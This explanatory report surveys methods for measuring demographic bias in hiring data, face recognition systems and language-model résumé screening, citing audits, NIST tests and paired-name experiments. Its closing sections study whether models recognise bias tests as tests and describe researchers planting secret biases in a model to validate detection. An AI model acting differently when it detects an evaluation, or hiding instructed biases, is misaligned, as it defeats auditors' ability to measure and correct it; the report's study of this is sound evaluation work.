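Often the only way to get more records of a small group is to take them from somewhere else. This can create a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. If the warehouse company added supervisors' records from a restaurant chain, it would have more women in its data, but the signs of a good supervisor might differ between restaurants and warehouses.

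In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at one hospital, then added patients from another to the training data. This sometimes helped and sometimes hurt: data from hospital 443 improved the ranking of patients by risk at hospital 243 by 0.08, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, but made it 0.01 worse at hospital 420. The hospitals differed in their patients and in their death rates, which were 1.9% at one hospital and 5% to 10% at the others.

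Shen and colleagues chose among hospitals by training a second model to tell two hospitals' records apart. The more easily the model could separate the records, the less similar the hospitals were taken to be. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the ranking score from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

Better overall ranking did not always come with smaller disparities. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals cut the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups at hospital 443 from 33 to 5 percentage points, but raised it at hospital 199 from 20 to 45 points. Shen and colleagues think small samples probably explain the increase. Only 42 of hospital 199's 2,529 patients were black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven black patients, and one more error among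 them would change their accuracy by about 14 points.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used the same hospitals to test common rules for choosing extra data. They started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added up to 1,000 from another. Increasing a group's share of the training data had no statistically significant relationship with the change in the model's accuracy for that group. Neither the number of patients added from the group nor the similarity between the hospitals' patients predicted the change. At hospital 458, adding data from any of the other hospitals improved accuracy for black and white patients but nearly always reduced it for patients in the category "Other". At hospital 420, even adding data from the same hospital sometimes reduced accuracy for minority patients.

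Tan and colleagues found a closer link with what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that a model predicts will die and the share that does. If 12% of a group dies and the model predicts death for only 5%, it must be wrong about at least 7% of the group, so its accuracy cannot exceed 93%. They therefore recommend adding data that correct this difference. The rule's usefulness is limited because a hospital must first train a model with each candidate dataset and know what happened to enough patients from each group. A model can also predict the right number of deaths but for the wrong patients.

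The researchers also tried recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's scores to match how often the outcome occurs. They used data from 200 additional patients to fit a rule that could stretch or compress the scores but never reverse their order. The table shows how accuracy changed after they added the best, median or worst dataset for each group.

| Dataset added | Black patients: without / with recalibration | "Other" patients: without / with | White patients: without / with |
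|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 / +3.4 points | +6.1 / +8.7 points | +2.3 / +2.8 points |
| Median | +0.6 / +1.5 points | +1.2 / +0.1 points | +0.7 / +2.2 points |
| Worst | −4.1 / −5.9 points | −3.4 / −13.0 points | −3.4 / +1.2 points |

Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing data carefully and then recalibrating generally works best. The figures support this clearly for white patients, but less clearly for the other groups. For black patients, the best result came without recalibration, and for both minority groups recalibration made the worst result worse. Many of the differences are also within the margin of error. A sample of 200 patients may be too small to recalibrate scores for minorities, since at a hospital where 5% of patients are black it would include about ten black patients. The researchers also used the results themselves to identify the best datasets, which a hospital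 could not do in advance.

### Diversity of labels, settings and measurements

A dataset can include equal numbers of people from every group and still lack the variety that a model needs.

Mistaken labels can ruin even a large dataset. Albiero and colleagues used two photo collections, and one of them, VGGFace2, contains many photos labelled with the wrong person's name. When they applied their best training method to this collection and tested the model on photos of celebrities, it recognised only 0.01% of pairs for both sexes. The rates were equal, but the model was useless. They then trained on a cleaned collection with the same number of people and only a fifth as many images, and recognition rose to 42% for men and 21% for women. They suspect that wrong labels and poor-quality photos caused the earlier failure.

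Labels for ethnicity can also make a dataset look more balanced than it is. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) scored how strongly each face matched four ethnic categories. In one version of their method, they averaged the scores of each person's photos, found the ethnic group with the lowest average, removed its lowest-scoring person, and repeated this. They report that models trained on data balanced by these scores consistently did better than models trained on equal numbers of people per category. But this procedure removes the people whose appearance fits the categories least well, who may include many people of mixed ancestry. A developer who used it would need to check that the model still worked for these people.

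When data come from too few settings, a problem can go unnoticed until the model is tested on new data. Raumanns and colleagues trained their skin-lesion models on images taken with dermatoscopes, which magnify the skin. When they tested the models on smartphone photos from Brazil, accuracy fell substantially, and differences between the sexes no longer followed the same pattern. On dermatoscope images from Italy, accuracy also fell, but the differences between the sexes were smaller. A balanced result from one clinic or camera may not hold for another.

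The deepfake detectors failed in another way. In the standard videos, the real and fake clips showed different people. When Wu and colleagues tested the detectors on real and fake clips of the same people, their ability to tell real from fake fell to about chance. The detectors had probably learnt something about the people instead of signs of forgery. Balancing the training data by sex, race and age did not prevent this.

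Adding more women's records to the hiring tool's training data would not make up for unfair ratings, data from a single warehouse, or a form that measures experience only as years of unbroken employment.

### Reweighting and synthetic data

A company that cannot collect more records can reweight the ones it has, which means changing how much each record counts in training. Suppose its training data cover 800 men and 200 women. If each man's record is given a weight of 0.625 and each woman's a weight of 2.5, both sexes have a total weight of 500, and errors about women matter more during training. Oversampling does much the same by duplicating women's records.

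Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed weights that also take account of the outcome:

**weight = (group's share × outcome's share) / share with both**

Suppose managers gave good ratings to 480 of the 800 men and 80 of the 200 women. Women make up 20% of the records and good ratings make up 56%, but women with good ratings make up only 8%. Reweighting gives each of these women a weight of 0.2 × 0.56 / 0.08, or 1.4, and each woman with a poor rating a weight of 0.73. After the same calculation for men, good ratings make up 56% of the total weight for each sex. Amsterdam used reweighting in its welfare screening model.

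These weights remove the link between sex and ratings from the training data as a whole, but they don't identify which women received unfair ratings. A good supervisor whose manager marked her down is still labelled a poor one, though her record counts for less. If the original ratings were accurate, the weights may also make the model's scores less well calibrated. The data still cover only 200 women, and Tan and colleagues warn that a model trained on duplicated records may learn the peculiarities of the few people those records describe.

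Synthetic data are artificial records, usually produced by a model trained on real ones. They can add variety that duplicating existing records cannot, such as images of a skin lesion from new angles. Ktena and others, cited by Raumanns and colleagues, found that AI-generated images improved fairness in models for tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin conditions. Yucer and others, cited by Neto and colleagues, altered the apparent ethnicity of faces in training photos, which reduced bias but also lowered overall accuracy.

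Synthetic records can repeat the errors of the real ones. If a generator learnt from the records of 200 women whose managers had underrated them, it could produce 10,000 more records with the same low ratings. The company should therefore test any model trained on synthetic records on real women whose data neither the model nor the generator has used. It should judge those women's work by something other than their managers' ratings.

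## Accuracy tests by demographic group: the record of face analysis

Testers can measure the errors of a finished product without knowing how its maker trained it. They collect cases with known answers, label each case with the person's group, run the product on them and calculate error rates for each group. If they run several products on the same cases, they can also compare the products. This method suits face analysis because a tester can know who appears in a photo, while nobody knows how a rejected job applicant would have performed in the job.

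### Gender Shades

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of three commercial products that classify a person's sex from a photo. *Intersectionality Goes Analytical* (2022) lists the makers as Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The test set was 1,270 photos of members of parliament from Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled each photo by sex and skin type, using a scale from dermatology. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) describes the set as balanced on both attributes, which means roughly 300 photos for each of the four combinations.

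According to *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Chance cannot explain such a gap in groups of this size.

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, but *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) points out that one of them did best on darker-skinned men. An auditor who compared only women with men, or only darker with lighter skin, would have underestimated the problem. The audit also did not establish the cause, and the same paper cites later experiments in which skin type by itself had very little effect on the classification.

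### The effect of naming companies

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, retested the three products and added two that *Gender Shades* had not covered. All three named companies had released updates within seven months of the first audit, and Raji and Buolamwini found that accuracy had improved most for darker-skinned women.

| | Error for darker-skinned women | Error for all photos |
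|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, IBM and Face++ | Fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points | Fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points |
| Amazon (not in the first audit) | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not in the first audit) | 22.5% | 6.6% |

These results support, but don't prove, the idea that publicity leads companies to improve. The companies named in the first audit improved, while Amazon's error was still close to the worst found in that audit. But the first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos, so their products might also have improved from a worse start. Five companies are too few to rule out other explanations, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not pick the first three at random. The named companies also knew what kind of photos the auditors used, and may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on other pictures. A stronger study would test named and unnamed companies before and after the publicity,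 and use new photos for the second test.

### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, who run the face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), make this distinction in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019). They object that people often cite studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies did not test.

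A face recognition program turns each photo into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the program treats the photos as showing the same person. A false match occurs when the score for photos of two different people reaches the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when the score for two photos of the same person falls below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. On a phone, a false non-match only makes the owner try again. In a police search, a false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect.

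Most systems apply one threshold to everyone, because they usually cannot adjust it for the person in the photo. A modest difference in scores between groups can then produce a large difference in false matches. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and that the average is 20 in group A and 30 in group B. With a threshold of 60, about one in 32,000 pairs in group A would be falsely matched, compared with one in 740 in group B, which is 43 times as often.

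NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that scores can shift in this way when a developer's training photos include too few people from a group. Albiero and colleagues' experiments with sex-balanced training data do not test this explanation, because they measured false non-matches. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for comparing false non-matches at a fixed false match rate instead of a fixed threshold, because fixing the rate hides any difference in false matches.

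The problem grows when a program searches a database. If it compares a photo with N people one by one, and each comparison has a false match rate f, NIST gives the chance of at least one false match as

**1 − (1 − f)^N, or about N × f when this is small**

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the example of an invented database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the database returns a false match about 20% of the time (20,000 / 100,000), and a search for a man who isn't in it does so about 0.8% of the time. The women's rate is 25 times the men's, even though women make up a fifth of the database. Some programs search in ways that this calculation doesn't fit, so testers have to measure their errors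 directly.

### NIST's tests from 2019 to 2026

For the 2019 report, Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

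In the application photos, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which fits the explanation about training data. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

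False non-matches depended more on how the photos were taken. In mugshots, which police take under standard conditions, black and white people had the fewest of these errors. In the lower-quality border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more than others. NIST attributes this to cameras, which can underexpose dark skin or photograph very tall and very short travellers at an awkward angle.

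NIST's search test of December 2025 used a database of about 350,000 people and covered eight groups, defined by sex and four regions of birth. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who weren't in the database returned a false match. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or roughly 40%. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of the 200-fold difference arises because the database held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women. Adjusting for that reduces the difference to about 60-fold.

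These gaps persist in newer results. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) presented an algorithm that returned a false match in one of every 16 searches for East Asian women. But products vary so much that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. In 2019 NIST found that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes the differences for today's top-ranked algorithms as very low. NIST advises anyone who runs such a system to set the threshold for the group with the most false positives. This protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

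### A British test of a police system

British police use a Cognitec program to compare images of unknown people, such as stills from security cameras, with custody photos in the Police National Database. They run an estimated 25,000 searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of a test of this program that the government commissioned.

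The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photos with equal numbers of Asian, black and white women and men. With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the database. These searches alone would have shown no disparity. The laboratory then ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any result was a false positive.

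| Threshold | People in the database found | False positives, all searches | Black women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate for black women was 9.9%. The test included only 60 black women, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 15%, but even the lower end is far above the rate for black men.

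At a threshold of 0.9 the false positives disappeared, but a different disparity appeared. The program found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the black people. It is harder to say whom this disparity harms, because a missed match may help an offender and fail a victim.

The test found no false positives in 3,914 searches at a threshold of 0.9, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.08%. It could be somewhat higher, because each volunteer supplied about ten photos, so the searches were not fully independent. The real database holds over 19 million custody photos, roughly 100 times as many as the test database. If the program compares photos one by one, its false positive rate could rise almost in proportion to the number of photos.

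Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a facial recognition system with known bias after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the police and the Home Office, the interior ministry.

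The Home Office replied that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant bias" and would test it in early 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. That assurance means little without knowing the smallest gap between demographic groups that the independent test could have detected.

### A test set built with consent

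Developers have often collected photos of people from the internet without asking them. Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) presents an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which its developers also described in *Nature*. The benchmark contains more than 10,000 images of almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions. Sony paid the participants. It also told them about the project and its risks before they agreed, according to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*.

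*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists labels for the camera and the surroundings, such as lighting and distance, as well as for demographics. A tester can check whether a model fails on a group of people or on dim photos, while Gender Shades could not separate the two. FHIBE's developers confirmed several known biases and found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she/her" partly because those people's hairstyles vary more. Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI* reports that no company's dataset fully met the benchmark.

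Getting participants' consent and paying them makes such a dataset expensive. This one averages about 25 people per country, which is too few to compare women and men within most countries.

### From test results to arrests

Test photos are usually better than those police work with. In the British test, most faces were sharp and clearly visible, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Grother shows that a program can give two different people a high similarity score when it compares a face of only 32 by 24 pixels. NIST warns that poor photos increase false non-matches, but may widen or narrow the gaps between demographic groups in false matches, depending on the algorithm.

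Testers also cannot know whom police will search for. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the people searched for had matched national arrest figures. False positives here are people in the database whom the program wrongly ranked first.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false positives if searches follow arrests | Share if searches cover all groups equally |
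|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% | 19% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% | 37% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% | 12% |
| White women | 13% | 14% | 8% |
| White men | 69% | 29% | 4% |

The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Black women's share of false positives falls from 37% to 9% because police arrest few of them, but the algorithm's bias still keeps it at about nine times their share of arrests.

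Some groups have no separate results. The British volunteers included 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity, but the laboratory reported no separate figures for them. NIST's latest search test has no category for American Indians, the group with the highest false match rates in its 2019 mugshot tests.

These tests also don't measure what officers do with a match. Police often search without a threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the right person is in the database. If that person isn't there, all 50 are wrong, and an innocent person's safety depends on the officers who review the faces. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at this task and that their accuracy varies with their own sex and race and with those of the people in the photos.

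Documented wrongful arrests show how the review can fail. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine such arrests in the United States by March 2026. A Washington Post investigation from January 2025, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, had found eight. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Police could probably have ruled out most of the eight people arrested by checking alibis or through other routine work.

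Asking a witness to confirm a match may not help, because the program has already picked someone who resembles the suspect, and that person will stand out among the other photos in a line-up. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven arrests to line-ups of this kind.

Most of the known victims of false face matches are black, though a white man in Florida has also sued over one. These cases cannot show how much of that pattern comes from the algorithms, since it could also come from whom police search for, whose photos they hold or how officers treat a match. The cases also cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests followed a face search or how many mistakes never became public.

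The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid ran face recognition in many stores to spot suspected shoplifters. After false matches, staff confronted customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. In a rare comparison from actual use, federal regulators found higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly black and Asian communities, and they banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Because the comparison was between stores, the disparity could come from worse cameras or different watchlists as well as from the algorithm's errors on black and Asian faces.

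## Paired-input experiments on language models

A paired-input test suits hiring because, unlike an accuracy test, it doesn't need cases with known answers. If a tester submits the same application twice and changes only the name, both copies should get the same response, whether or not the applicant is suitable. Most recent experiments of this kind examine large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many employers now use these models to screen résumés.

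### From employers to language models

Economists developed the method, which they call a correspondence experiment, to study human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a study in which they sent fictitious résumés with distinctively white or black names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). The callback rate for black names was 6.5%, about 3.2 percentage points lower than for white names, which is an impact ratio of about 0.67. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

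A tester can submit thousands of identical résumés to a language model because it can process each request separately, whereas an employer might notice the duplicates. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in their first and last names. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

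Suppose one pair is Emily Baker and Lakisha Robinson, both applying to be office assistants. If the model gives the same answer for both, the pair adds nothing to the gap. If the answer is yes only for Emily, the pair counts once in favour of white names. The results for GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, were as follows.

| Model's answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same for both applicants | 22,628 |
| Yes only to the white name | 953 |
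| Yes only to the black name | 443 |

**gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points**

If names made no difference, about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs should fall on each side. The count of 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. Pairs that share a job posting are not fully independent, but the gap remained significant when Gao and colleagues allowed for this.

GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio was about 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, approved about 25% and favoured women by 5.8 percentage points, a ratio of about 0.8. A model that approves nearly all applicants can hardly fail the four-fifths rule, even when names clearly affect its answers.

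### What a changed name can show

When two copies differ only in the name, any gap between their results must come from the name or from random variation in the model's output. But the experiment measures only the effect of particular names on one model with one prompt. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also suggest a person's education, income and citizenship. A gap between black and white names may therefore partly reflect class. The test also cannot detect a penalty for career breaks, because both copies contain the same breaks.

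A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. GPT-5.4-mini, released in 2026, gave the two applicants different answers in 1,775 pairs, or about one in 14, which was more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. It favoured the white name in 871 of these pairs and the black name in 904, so the gap was only 0.1 points. A tester could check whether the names caused the different answers by submitting the same text twice and counting how often the answer changes.

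Names are also only one way to signal a user's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled that the user was black or white through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers. The effects of different lists of names were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), but the effects of dialect correlated only weakly with those of the other signals (0.49 on average). Names usually produced little or no average difference between black and white users, while dialect and labels often did. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals favoured black users and others favoured white users. A model that passes a test with names may therefore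 still treat people differently because of how they write.

The comparison also fails if different groups' names end up on different applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found this mistake in part of their own study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. When they reworded the instructions, applicants with black names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with white names averaged 3.43. The black names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference almost vanished.

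### Findings that conflict

In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Keita et al., 2026) reports that in these tests white names came out ahead in 85% of comparisons and female names in only 11.1%, and that black men fared worst.

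Gao and colleagues found the reverse in newer models. Nine of the 13 models they tested from 2024 or later favoured black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results would not be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that signalled a sex and one of six ethnic groups. Each model played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. The male versions got higher estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, but they also used different wording. A man might be a "technical lead" and a woman a "people manager". In a smaller test with four models, the researchers separated the effect of wording from that of name, title and pronouns. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all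 eight combinations, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in only four.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to a standard Japanese format and had five models rate them under 12 male and 12 female names. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and tested each profile under 40 names. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

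| Study | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Match résumés to job descriptions | Three embedding models | White names ahead in 85% of comparisons, female names in 11% |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | GPT-3.5-turbo | White names ahead by 2.1 percentage points, men by 1.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no to an interview | 13 newer models (12 for sex) | From no clear gap to leads of 3.0 points for black names and 5.8 for women |
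| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Five mostly older models | Male versions 1.0% to 2.8% higher |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Rate from 1 to 10 | Five models | Women 0.16 points higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Rate, decide or rank | Five recent models | No significant difference in 36 comparisons |

The 85% figure, which is far larger than the others, is the share of comparisons in which white names came out ahead. It doesn't measure the size of their lead, and even a tiny lead in every comparison would make it 100%.

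Older studies also had conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which models gave the least favourable advice about black women, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that in India, one study found that models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect of caste, region or gender.

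### Newer models or different tasks

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected for the older bias when adjusting their models' responses, then moved closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names in 2023, GPT-4o-mini favoured black names by 0.6 points in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap in 2026. But the audit included only one model from 2023, and GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, favoured black names by 1.6 points, the second-largest such gap among the newer models.

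Studies also reach different conclusions about the same model.

| Model | Yes or no to an interview (Gao and colleagues) | Another task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Women ahead by 1.9 percentage points | Men's estimated salary $899 higher (Keita and colleagues) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No clear gap between the sexes | Women rated higher on Japanese résumés (Hoffstedde and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Women ahead by 0.5 points | No clear gap on Japanese résumés (Hoffstedde and colleagues) |

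A model's age can't explain these differences. The task, the language or the wording of the résumés must also matter.

The two audits of the newest models conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the four models from 2026 favoured black names by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. In the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, hiring decisions averaged over five models favoured white names by 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points in favour of white names to 0.2 in favour of black names. The models' ratings favoured black names by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, but this was not significant after correction. The dispute is therefore over gaps of about a percentage point, which can still affect many people. Among a million applicants, half of them black and half white, a one-point gap would mean 5,000 fewer interviews for one group.

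### Ratings, rankings and forced choices

Vohra and Ravikiran designed their study to test another explanation, that the format of the question determines who benefits. Martin Lukk had found such an effect in a 2026 test of how models allocate charitable aid. Black applicants gained 0.09 points when models rated requests one at a time, while Asian applicants lost 0.067 positions when models ranked requests side by side.

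This reversal did not appear in hiring, lending or triage. Vohra and Ravikiran had extra data for hiring, which allowed them to rule out a ranking penalty there for black names as large as the one Lukk found for Asian names. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage. When they repeated Lukk's test with his materials, both results were in the same directions as his, but neither was statistically significant.

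The order of applicants had a clearer effect. In groups of four, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions. In standardised units, this was about twice the largest effect of any group, although the data could not establish that it was larger. An auditor can cancel out the order effect by shuffling the applicants, but an employer that always lists them alphabetically could create a disparity between ethnic groups whose surnames tend to start with different letters.

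Forbidding ties can have a much larger effect. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) ran 41,717 résumé comparisons on nine models. When the models had to choose between a résumé with signs of an Anglo background and one with signs of another ethnic background, the impact ratio was 0.39, as if one side had won 28% of the comparisons and the other 72%. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. When forced to choose, the models also mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and tended to prefer a résumé with an extra section on interests and activities even if that section gave no sign of ethnicity.

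Chen and Xiao call the ratio of 0.39 spurious, and it is certainly a poor measure of how much weight a model gives to ethnicity when applicants' qualifications differ. But an employer with one interview left to offer has to choose between tied applicants. If its software always breaks ties against the same group, that group loses interviews, so an auditor should use the same format as the employer.

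*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also found that groups fared differently when applicants were equally qualified. When nine models had to choose between such applicants, they generally picked white men least often, though GPT-5 picked the groups almost equally. For a sales job that required German, the differences shrank or reversed. When one applicant was better qualified, the models wrongly favoured each group at similar rates.

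### Ten instruments, ten models

An audit score might still help a buyer choose the least biased model if different audits ranked the models in the same order. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, tested whether they do by running ten audits on ten models. One audit asked a model to choose between equally good male and female candidates, one had it describe invented people, and another checked which person it matched a pronoun to.

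Eight of the ten instruments detected gender bias related to occupations. The questions in the other two were so direct about stereotypes that the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. But the instruments' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, their agreement was 0.07, while random rankings would average 0.12.

The ten models might have been too similar to rank, so Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. For several instruments, the rankings from one half of the questions then matched those from the other half more closely. Rankings from different instruments still did not agree, which suggests that the instruments measure different things.

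The direction of the gender bias varied with the task. The models favoured women overall when they had to choose a candidate, but followed male stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted pronouns. In a similar test of social class, they chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

Guey and colleagues rebuilt the instruments with only 12 to 40 questions each, and they could not rule out weak agreement between the rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every forced choice between male and female candidates, so the ranking leaves it out, even though refusing may have been the right response. A company comparing two vendors is better off testing both products on its own task than relying on a general bias score.

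### Realistic prompts and recognised tests

A short, artificial prompt may produce more careful answers than a real hiring system would. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported in 2025 that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Keita and colleagues report that the gap in interview rates then reached 12 percentage points in favour of black and female candidates. This is much larger than the gaps Gao and colleagues found with a bare prompt, so auditors should include the job description and instructions the employer uses.

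Models might also behave differently because a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models earlier requests and asked what each was for. When four applications differed only in the racial associations of the applicants' names, the models called the request a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also ranked all four applicants equally in every case.

The models also gave equal ranks every time when applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the identical qualifications rather than a hidden preference. The researchers then mixed applicants of different quality, which made the purpose of the test less obvious. The models described only 2% of these requests as fairness tests, and still showed no clear racial difference. They described none of the single applications that way. Recognising the test therefore probably doesn't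 explain why this study found no significant gap.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers asked. When they offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five possible answers, models chose it for 70% of the mixed groups and 74% of similar groups that contained no racial comparison.

### Planted disparities

A finding of no bias is more convincing if the same test can detect a deliberately added bias. Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of known sizes to their triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

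| Disparity planted | Disparity recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger planted disparities but not the two smaller ones, which are closer in size to the effects in dispute. Planting disparities in the rankings also tests only the analysis, not whether the prompts would reveal a preference the model has.

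A researcher can test the whole procedure by deliberately biasing the model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favour or disfavour applicants with certain traits without mentioning it. Their method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and got the direction right each time.

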